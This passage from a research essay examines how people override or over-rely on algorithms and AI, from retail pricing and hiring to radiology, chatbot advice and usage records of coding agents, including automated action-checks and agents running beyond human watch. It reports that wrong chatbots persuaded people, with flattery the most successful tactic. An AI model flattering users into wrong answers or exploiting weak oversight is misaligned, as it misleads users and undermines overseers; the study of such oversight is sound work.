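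Managers were mostly sticking to what they had done before the algorithm, which was to cut prices whenever stock seemed likely to be left over at the end of the sale. An algorithm that maximizes revenue will sometimes leave clothes unsold, because a lower price would lose more on the items that sell anyway than it would gain from extra sales. In the winter of 2010, the median recommendation was no price cut, while the median manager's decision was a cut of about 20%.

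When there were more prices to set, managers of Zara's own shops overrode the algorithm more often, apparently to simplify their work by merging price categories. Franchise managers overrode it slightly less often. Overloaded managers may therefore defer to an algorithm or fall back on a familiar rule of thumb.

Zara tried to reduce overrides by changing what managers saw on the screen. In the summer of 2011, it began to show them the revenue measure that the algorithm was maximizing, which had no clear effect. A year later, it added each manager's result for the same week of the previous year, so that managers could judge whether the current figure was good. Franchise managers then followed the algorithm about 9.5 percentage points more often, relative to managers of Zara's own shops. The increase was largest, at about 15 points, among those who had followed it least, while those who had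 followed it most began to follow it slightly less.

This estimate is uncertain because Zara introduced the new screen in every country at once, and the comparison group, managers of Zara's own shops, had helped design it. Zara deliberately kept the right to override the algorithm throughout, and after five years of experience with it, managers still departed from more than 30% of its recommendations.

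The data also allow a rough estimate of how quickly overrides decline without such a change. In the simplest of Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's models, adherence was about 1.3 percentage points higher for each additional sale a manager had worked with the algorithm. At that rate, with two sales a year, an override rate of 39% would take about seven years to halve. This estimate indicates only the rough scale, because their more detailed models give much larger and less plausible estimates for experience.

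Adherence to algorithms can stay low or decline over time. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a consumer electronics company whose experts were still overriding an inventory system more than 80% of the time after a year. A 2011 Kentucky law made judges consider a risk score when setting bail. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges changed their decisions at first, then gradually returned to their old habits.

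### A robust veto or a reason to remove it

These studies could encourage someone who expects a lasting human veto, because people overrode algorithms often, for years, and with their employers' knowledge. Someone who expects gradual disempowerment could reply that the overrides were mostly expensive mistakes, and that employers will eventually stop tolerating them. The table shows what the firms had done by the end of each study.

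| Setting | How often people overrode | Effect on results | What happened to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring at 15 firms | 22% of possible exceptions | Recruits of managers with more exceptions left sooner | Kept during the study; later changes not reported |
| Car parts retailer | Not reported | Profitability 5.77% lower, but higher for growing products | Tested in an experiment; later changes not reported |
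| Zalando | 7% of daily prices | No significant effect on profits overall | Blocked for some products in experiments; researchers propose a filter |
| Nine hotels | 16% of price changes, plus long periods of inaction | Full delegation would avoid 4% to 36% of losses, according to a model | Kept |
| Zara | 39% and 54% in 2010; more than 30% in 2013 | The algorithm raised revenue by 5.8% in a pilot | Kept, with a new screen to discourage overrides |

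One weakness of the optimistic reading is that a person can override often without having an effective veto. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. A manager who overrides 220 at random will reject about 22 wrong ones and 198 right ones, letting about 78% of the errors through. A manager who overrides only 70, rejecting 50 wrong ones and 20 right ones, has a much more effective veto. Most of the bail judges seem to have resembled the first manager.

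The last column is evidence against the pessimistic reading, since none of these firms is known to have abolished the right to override, even where it was costly. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company that has removed its managers from a decision has no overrides to study. For example, the life insurers that Grove and Meehl mention, which followed the actuarial finding over their own physicians, would not appear in such a table. Field studies of overrides therefore overrepresent firms that like human discretion, or at least have not yet removed it.

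Firms may also do better by restricting overrides than by banning them. Suppose managers make 100 overrides, of which 40 gain €10 each and 60 lose €8 each. A ban would save the firm the net loss of €80. But if the firm can predict which overrides will lose money well enough to block 45 of those and only 10 of the profitable ones, the remaining overrides earn €180. Zalando's experiments suggest that firms can make such predictions. The car parts retailer could use an even simpler rule and let merchants override only for growing products.

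Both sides could cite a restricted veto as support for their view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to control the system as a whole and intervene where it matters, which is roughly what a good filter would allow. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the manager no longer decides when to intervene, and that each improvement in the algorithm would justify blocking a few more of her decisions. She would also get less practice at the decisions she is no longer allowed to make.

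A high override rate does more harm as the algorithm improves. If the program in the example made 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations instead of 100, the manager who overrode 220 at random would correct about 4 errors and spoil about 216 good recommendations. Her behavior would be the same as before, but her employer would have more reason to stop it. Many of the algorithms in these studies were simple or are now old, so the same habits may cause larger losses today than the firms tolerated then.

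## Experiments on whether people catch an AI system's errors

A manager whose program makes 20 errors in 1,000 recommendations should seldom override it, but her power to do so is of little use unless she notices most of those 20. Company records rarely show whether she does, because nobody knows at the time which recommendations are wrong. Experimenters can plant errors and count how many of them people catch.

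### Why people stop checking

Long before language models, researchers found that people using automated systems tend to accept the system's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. They called this *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that the bias leads to two kinds of error. A manager makes an error of commission if she interviews an applicant because a program scored him highly, although his file shows he is unsuitable. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a forged reference because the program did not flag it.

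In a 2010 review of this research, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices make these errors, that training and instructions do not reliably prevent them, and that people monitor automation worst when they are also handling other tasks.

Over-reliance can build gradually. If the program is right about the first fifty applicants, the manager reads the next file less closely. The score also anchors her judgment, just as seeing the model's forecast first anchored participants' own forecasts in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment. She can accept a score she doubts with one click, but overriding it means rereading the file and perhaps defending her decision. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

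Aghion and Tirole's model implies that a manager investigates less as the program improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses another economic model to show that this can make her decisions worse overall. In a simplified version, the right decision is worth 1 to the manager, and avoiding the effort of reading a file carefully is worth 0.2. Careful reading always reveals the right decision, so she does it only if the program has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the program is right for 75% of applicants and she can't tell which, she reads every file and makes no mistakes. If it improves to 85%, she stops reading and makes the wrong decision 15% of the time.

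### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters, each of whom reviewed 44 applications for a software job that required mathematical ability. The applications described real people whose mathematics scores were known from an international survey. Recruiters worked alone or with one of three AI systems, and those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. All recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table shows their results on the last 32 applications, after a practice period with feedback.

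| AI that the recruiter used | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiter | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Stronger | 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters spent about 11 seconds less on each application with the stronger AI than with the weaker one, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that they made worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52), and a measure that also counted the recruiters' confidence gave a borderline result (*p* between 0.05 and 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He also notes that the recruiters read differently worded descriptions of the two systems, so the wording may have affected them more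 than the percentages did.

Collins thinks the recruiters' overrides were a bigger problem than their inattention. Those with the stronger AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, so their overrides lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Recruiters with the perfect AI had read that its recommendations were almost always correct, but they still rejected about 15% of them.

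### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Doctors also miss many errors in an AI's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so part of the gap may be due to good advice raising accuracy rather than bad advice lowering it.

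AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a smaller study that did compare the same readers with and without AI. Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine 60 cases, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. When the AI marked a healthy breast as suspicious, though, readers cleared 39% of these cases, compared with 21% alone. Readers could apparently dismiss many of the AI's false alarms, but were reassured when it marked nothing.

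The readers looked at the missed cancer cases slightly less, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation was about 4% shorter. These changes seem too small to explain why they missed so many more cancers. They may have seen something suspicious and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

False alarms from an AI mislead some doctors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak spots in the brain's arteries. When the AI wrongly marked a scan, the share of inexperienced readers' ratings that called it unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. The share for the most experienced readers stayed at 63%.

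Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

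All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. The course did not fully protect them from the AI's errors, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the course helped.

People sometimes defer less to an AI than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. However, the AI raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was lower when the first opinion came from the AI (80.8%) than when it came from a person (85.0%).

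### Wrong answers from language models

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people catch a chatbot's errors on short reasoning problems whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some problems and the obvious wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

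In the first study, of 359 people, those without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the problems correctly. Those who could use it answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the problems and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them. Access to the chatbot also raised their confidence by 11.7 percentage points, although half of its answers were wrong.

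Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% figure overstates the surrender. People without the chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong, often presumably by choosing the same obvious answer, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would have made the mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Neither figure distinguishes people who didn't check the answer from those who checked it and missed the mistake.

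In a second study, 170 of 485 participants used the chatbot at most once, and their accuracy hardly depended on whether it was right. Trust in AI was higher among participants who used the chatbot more often. An average across all participants therefore combines people who rely on AI too much with people who rarely use it.

Longer experience with a bad adviser doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five questions about subjects such as physics and probability with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without this feedback, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded them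 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

Jones and colleagues chose hard questions. Each had two possible answers, and people in an earlier test got only 47% right, so participants could seldom recognize a wrong argument from their own knowledge. A manager is in a similar position when she cannot judge an applicant's technical skills. Participants relied heavily on the chatbot from the beginning, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of errors.

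*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds that people with AI advice are less willing to admit that they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid for accuracy. This can remove a safeguard before a decision is made, since a manager who admits that she can't judge an applicant may ask a colleague, but may decide anyway if she has a plausible recommendation.

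### When a person and an AI do better together

On average, a human and an AI working together do worse than the better of the two does alone, although firms often keep a person in the process because they expect the combination to do better than either. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the human and the AI performed better alone.

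According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI were most promising when people outperformed the AI, and when the task was to create something such as text. People who can't outperform the AI usually can't tell which of its answers to reject, and giving them the final decision usually lowered accuracy when the AI was better. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where an AI alone was right 73% of the time and the results were worse when people had the final say.

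Most of these experiments used older systems, and newer ones outperform people at many more tasks. If the pattern holds, human review will reduce accuracy in a growing share of decisions. A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* already shows this problem. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases, half of them with a language model. The median score was 76% for physicians who used the model and 74% for those who didn't, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

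How a firm combines the two judgments also matters. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems. Combining human and AI diagnoses gave better results than using either alone, because people and AI systems made different mistakes that could cancel out. The people diagnosed the cases themselves rather than deciding whether to accept an AI's answer, so the AI could not influence their judgment. A firm could do the same by having a manager score applicants before she sees the program's scores, then averaging the two. She would still contribute to each decision but would no longer have a veto.

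### When a checker adds more errors than she removes

Someone who checks an AI's decisions can correct its errors but can also reverse decisions that were right. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. The checker corrects 40% of the errors and mistakenly reverses 1% of the correct decisions. She fixes 40 of the 100 wrong decisions but reverses 99 of the 9,900 correct ones, so the number of errors rises from 100 to 159.

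More generally, if the program is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the checker catches a share *c* of its errors and reverses a share *f* of its correct decisions, she improves accuracy only if

*c* > *f*(1 − *e*) / *e*.

With *f* at 1%, the catch rate she needs rises steeply as the program improves.

| Program's error rate | Catch rate at which the checker breaks even |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 19% |
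| 2% | 49% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 0.5% | Impossible, since it would exceed 100% |

A checker who catches 40% of a program's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct decisions helps when errors are common but does harm when they are rare. Over 10,000 cases, she fixes 400 decisions and spoils 90 if the program errs 10% of the time, but fixes only 40 and spoils 99 if it errs 1% of the time. In practice she may also check less carefully as errors become rarer, which would make the result worse.

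Real people may reverse far more than 1% of correct decisions. In Shaw and Nave's third study, participants without special incentives rejected 20.0% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 12.4% of its right ones. A checker with those rates would improve accuracy only if the program were wrong in more than 38% of cases. With a bonus for accuracy and immediate feedback, participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers and 7.8% of the right ones, which lowers the threshold to about 16%. Both thresholds are probably too low, because someone who rejects a wrong answer to these problems may replace it with another wrong answer. But the chatbot was wrong half the time, and people might reject fewer right answers from a system that was rarely wrong.

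A firm may still have good reason to keep a veto that lowers average accuracy, because the errors the checker fixes could be more serious than those she introduces. In the first example, her work is worthwhile, before counting her salary, if each error she fixes would have cost more than about 2.5 times as much as each one she adds (99/40). In cancer screening, for instance, a missed tumor is usually much worse than an unnecessary second test.

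The veto can also limit the damage from a breakdown. Suppose a software update makes the program wrong in 30% of its 10,000 cases. The same checker would then fix 1,200 decisions and wrongly overturn 70 correct ones, for a net gain of 1,130. Since she adds 59 errors in a normal batch, she improves accuracy overall if such breakdowns affect more than about one batch in twenty. This assumes that she would still catch 40% of the errors after months in which the program was nearly always right. Shaw and Nave's participants usually caught a smaller share, even without months of reliable performance to make them less watchful.

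The firm could also have the checker send the 139 decisions she disagrees with to a second person. If that person judges 90% of them correctly, the two of them fix 36 errors and spoil about 10 correct decisions. The veto then improves accuracy even though the program is wrong only 1% of the time. This adds 139 careful reviews to the original 10,000.

### What helps people notice errors

Feedback has the strongest support. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, combining payment with feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers and also led them to accept more right ones. That experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback, but Jones and colleagues found that feedback alone made a large difference. Hiring managers seldom get feedback quickly, if at all. A firm could provide some by adding files with known errors to a manager's work and telling her afterward which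 errors she missed, though none of these experiments tested this over months of real work.

Reviewers also need information they can use to challenge the AI. Irlenbusch describes a study by Wang and colleagues in which people improved loan decisions by correcting bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information and could question the advice. In two of the studies above, experience made radiologists less vulnerable to wrong suggestions. But when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced of the 27 radiologists who rated mammograms were wrong more often than right.

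The evidence on whether explanations help people catch errors is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a paper finding that they can reduce over-reliance. An explanation probably helps if it makes the answer easier to check, for example by pointing to the line of an application that the program relied on. A fluent argument for a wrong answer makes people less likely to catch the error. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, conversations with a chatbot persuaded people considerably more often than a bare statement of its answer, and flattery was the tactic most associated with success.

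The same literature includes evidence that "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before they can accept the AI's answer, can reduce over-reliance. For instance, people may have to write down their own answer first. This takes time, which a manager with two hundred files lacks. Time pressure made Shaw and Nave's participants less accurate, though it did not reliably change how often they followed wrong answers.

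Designers can also choose which errors a system makes. The mammography study suggests that an AI should raise more false alarms if that means missing fewer cancers, because readers can dismiss false alarms but tend to overlook what the AI leaves unmarked. However, readers spent a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none, so a system that marked too much would leave them less time to find what it missed.

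### How one person can be both averse and over-reliant

A manager can show both aversion and over-reliance in the same set of decisions. Suppose a program is wrong about 15 of 100 applicants and she overrides it 20 times, correctly in 5 cases and mistakenly in 15. She has rejected 15 good recommendations and accepted 10 bad ones. Her accuracy is 75%, which is close to that of Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the stronger AI. Telling her to trust the program more could prevent some of the 15 mistaken overrides but might also prevent some of the 5 correct ones, so she needs to get better at recognizing which recommendations are wrong.

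She can also be averse to the program when deciding whether to use it, then rely on it too much once she does. At first she compares the program with her own judgment, and continuing to decide for herself requires no change. She may value that control or remember a mistake the program made. Once she is using it, each recommendation is already on her screen, and disagreeing takes effort. Whether she sees its errors also matters. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants abandoned a model after watching it make mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues' participants kept following a chatbot whose mistakes they could not see.

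Some aversion could make a manager better at checking a program's decisions. In Dell'Acqua's model, a manager who underestimates the program catches more errors because she reads files she would otherwise skip. But this result depends on the assumption that a careful reading always reveals the right decision. If she is worse at the task than the program, reading more files could instead lead her to wrongly override it more often.

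For forecasts of how fast people will cede decisions, this means that people's resistance to a program before they adopt it is a poor guide to how carefully they will check it afterward. A firm might spend three years persuading reluctant managers to use a program, then find within weeks that they accept most of its errors. An experiment that offered people a choice between the program and their own judgment would have measured the reluctance behind the delay, but not how much control the managers gave up once they started using the program.

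## Usage records and surveys of generative AI and agents

If managers stop checking a program within weeks of adopting it, few researchers will observe the change. Companies that sell AI agents can observe it because they record when users approve, stop or correct an agent. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have published summaries of such records. These summaries are the most direct evidence of how delegation changes over months, but they mostly cover software work, and both companies profit when people delegate more.

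### From approving each action to stepping in

Claude Code is an Anthropic agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before acting unless the user had changed the settings. A user who turns these requests off can still interrupt the agent.

Experienced users turn off approval requests more often, according to a study that Anthropic published in February 2026 and that jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* summarizes. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with at least 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for newer users.

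CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a repost of the study's main findings, interprets this as a new way of supervising, in which people stop reviewing each action and intervene only when needed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect human control to take roughly this form. But people who stop checking actions beforehand also let more mistakes begin, so they have more to interrupt. The interruption rate, like an override rate, doesn't show how many errors they missed.

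The figures may also overstate how much any one person changes. According to MarketNews' *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study's captions, the approval data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared five months later must have averaged nearly five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another repost, includes the caveat that some users may have been adjusting the default settings to their preferences as they got to know the product.

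### How carefully people read what they approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who left permission requests on approved 97% of them, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

Most of the requests were probably safe, so approving 97% of them could have been sensible. To test whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check that uses another AI system to review each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

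The automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. If each had held a veto, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6% of the dangerous ones, only slightly more than the 89.0% the check stopped alone.

Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as they worked, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it reports that teams using the automated check submit about 25% more code changes.

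By June 2026, many users had stopped reviewing each command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests off. Almost half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. At that rate, all of them would have such a rule within a year.

Anthropic then made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Many users thus moved to handling only exceptions without having to trust the agent any more than before.

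Employers can decide for their staff whether to use the automated check. Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees, and an administrator can turn it off for everyone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Who makes the plan and who carries it out

People keep more control over what an agent does than over how it does it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and labeled who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

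A hiring manager who sets the criteria and lets a program apply them divides the work in a similar way. Her influence then depends on continuing to do the planning herself. The figures are averages over seven months, so they don't show whether people are gradually handing over the planning too.

People who know more about a task hand over more of it at a time. In sessions where the user seemed to be an expert, each instruction led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with 5 for novices. Sessions with intermediate or more skilled users also ended in verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. So the people who delegate most may also be the best at directing the agent, at least while they keep their expertise.

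### Whole tasks and joint work

The longest published series on delegation comes from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) defines automation as use focused on completing a task, and augmentation as use in which the person works with the AI, learns from it or asks it for feedback. "Directive" conversations are a type of automation in which the user hands over a task and gets the finished work back with little further discussion. Anthropic (2026) extended the series to November 2025.

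| Conversations from | Automated | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 32% |

By November 2025, more than half of the earlier increase in directive use, in which people hand over a task whole, had disappeared. Extending the trend in September would have produced a forecast that people would hand over every task this way within about three and a half years. Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation rose slightly again by February 2026.

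Some of the movement in the automated share may come from the choice of model used to classify conversations. When Appel and colleagues used the older model from their previous report to reclassify the August conversations, the share was 45% instead of 49%. That four-point difference is as large as the later fall.

People were also moving coding work from chat to Claude Code, which can lower the directive share in chat even if overall delegation is stable or rising. For example, if people give an AI 100 tasks in chat and hand over 40 of them whole, the directive share is 40%. If they then move 20 of those 40 to an agent, the share in chat falls to 25%, although they still hand over 40 tasks whole.

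The product seems to affect how much people delegate. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, but one user message in Claude Code. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 higher on average on a five-point scale of AI autonomy, and about two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task. The gap was still 0.26 among sessions that used Anthropic's Sonnet models. But people may choose Claude Code because they already intend to delegate.

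### Longer tasks and sudden switches

Between December 2025 and May 2026, users of OpenAI's agent Codex began giving it much longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used an AI to estimate how long an experienced person would need for tasks requested by a small sample of individual users. The share of active users who made at least one request estimated to take a person an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. For tasks of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

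People who use an agent more often are more likely to make at least one long request, even if their typical request hasn't changed. If all users were alike, about 2.8 times as many requests would explain the increase for one-hour tasks, but the increase for eight-hour tasks would require about 14 times as many. No single increase in use can explain both, so the requests probably became longer. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) warns that the estimates of task length are directional rather than exact.

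Adoption outside OpenAI has been fast but uneven. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that among people at outside organizations who used ChatGPT or Codex, the share using Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to around 17%, while among individual customers it was still below 1%. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, the heaviest-using tenth of firms generated 2.6 times as much AI output per active user as typical firms in January 2026, and 8.3 times as much in June. If heavier use helps these firms do better, their rivals have a reason to copy them, but most have not kept up so far.

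In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams used ChatGPT for nearly all of their AI output and Codex for almost none. Codex's share reached about 20% by early April and roughly 75% within a month after that. The company was running training sessions and encouraging staff to use Codex at the time. The rise resembles what one would expect if people follow their colleagues once enough of them have switched, although an AI company is an unusually favorable place for this to happen.

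Some employees now delegate more work to agents than they could watch. The heaviest 1% of Codex users at OpenAI ran at least about 71 hours of agent work a day, spread over several agents. To watch all of it in an eight-hour day, a person would have to follow about nine hours of agent work every hour. Such a user can check results and intervene occasionally, but cannot follow each decision. The median employee ran 2.5 hours a day, and about two thirds of users at outside organizations never ran two agents at once in the week that Johnston and colleagues examined.

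### Trust, new users and better models

Delegation could rise because the same people trust AI more, because new users have different habits, or because better models can handle longer tasks. It also rises when a product requires less supervision. The usage records contain some evidence for each cause.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Why it is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| The same people trust AI more | Experienced Claude Code users turn off approvals more often | Heavy users may have been more trusting from the start |
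| New users arrive | Codex use is growing fastest among people who aren't developers | Newcomers could raise or lower average delegation |
| Models improve | Codex users request much longer tasks | Users gained experience during the same months |
| Products ask for less supervision | People delegate more in Claude Code than in chat, even with similar models | People may choose the product that suits how much they want to delegate |

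Appel and colleagues found that directive use rose across many kinds of occupation in 2025, so a change in the mix of tasks could not explain the rise. But they could not tell how much of it came from growing trust rather than better models or a changing group of users.

Better models alone do not seem to explain why Claude Code works for longer without stopping. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of its turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* lists trust, more ambitious tasks and steady product improvements as likely causes. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so this evidence concerns a very small share of use.

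New users make averages harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, over six times as many as in February. Most of the June users therefore could not have been regular users in February, so the averages for the two months mainly describe different people.

Experience is associated with more delegation in some products and less in others. In chat, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier delegated whole tasks less than newer users and worked with the AI more. Their conversations were also about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed, after Anthropic adjusted for the task, model, country and type of use. Experience may teach people when to stay involved, but early adopters may also have been different from the start, and disappointed users may have left.

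A better study would follow the same people on similar tasks while the model and default settings stayed fixed. Companies could do this with the records they already hold by delaying an update for some randomly chosen users.

### Handing over personal decisions

Chatbot users also delegate decisions that depend on their own values. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Among other patterns, it measured "action distortion potential", in which a user leaves value-laden decisions or actions largely to the AI. In some conversations, users asked for complete messages to a romantic partner, with instructions on when to send them, and seemed to send them unchanged.

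Severe cases of this kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software. These figures suggest that some people cede personal decisions early, perhaps because no employer or colleague is watching. The usual expectation is that people cede routine decisions first and personal ones last.

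The share of such conversations also seemed to grow. In a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe cases became more common, especially from around June 2025. They also increased within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics explains at most part of the increase. But the people who gave ratings may have changed. For instance, as models made fewer basic errors, users may have had less reason to complain about them, so a larger share of the ratings would be about personal matters.

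Users rated these conversations more favorably than average. Their ratings were well below average, however, when they had acted on the AI's suggestions and showed signs of regret. People may therefore like handing over a decision at the time and object only after it turns out badly. The study found signs of such regretted actions in 0.018% of conversations, but it would have missed anyone who didn't return to the same conversation to complain.

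*Who's in Charge?* does not count deference or loss of skill as disempowering in itself. In its example, someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where she wants. But that skill matters for a human veto if the GPS might fail.

### Skill loss after regular use

Usage logs can't show whether people are losing skills, because the logs look the same whether someone can no longer do a task or just prefers not to. To tell the difference, researchers have to observe how people do the task without AI.

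In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Among patients examined without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

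Experienced doctors seem to have lost about a fifth of their detection rate within months. Because the study compared two periods, a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. The study also doesn't show how quickly the doctors would recover if they stopped using the AI. But if the effect is real, a hospital could lose part of its ability to work without the AI long before anyone decided to rely on it completely.

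People who use AI heavily don't report losing skills. In April 2026, Anthropic began a survey of its users and linked about 9,700 responses to records of how those people used Claude. 68% said they were learning more with AI, and 57% said it made their skills more valuable. People who delegated more were about as likely as everyone else to report learning. Anthropic notes that this doesn't rule out skill erosion, which people may not notice in themselves. Doctors like those in the Polish study, for example, usually don't know when they have missed a growth.

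### Worry about AI and use of it

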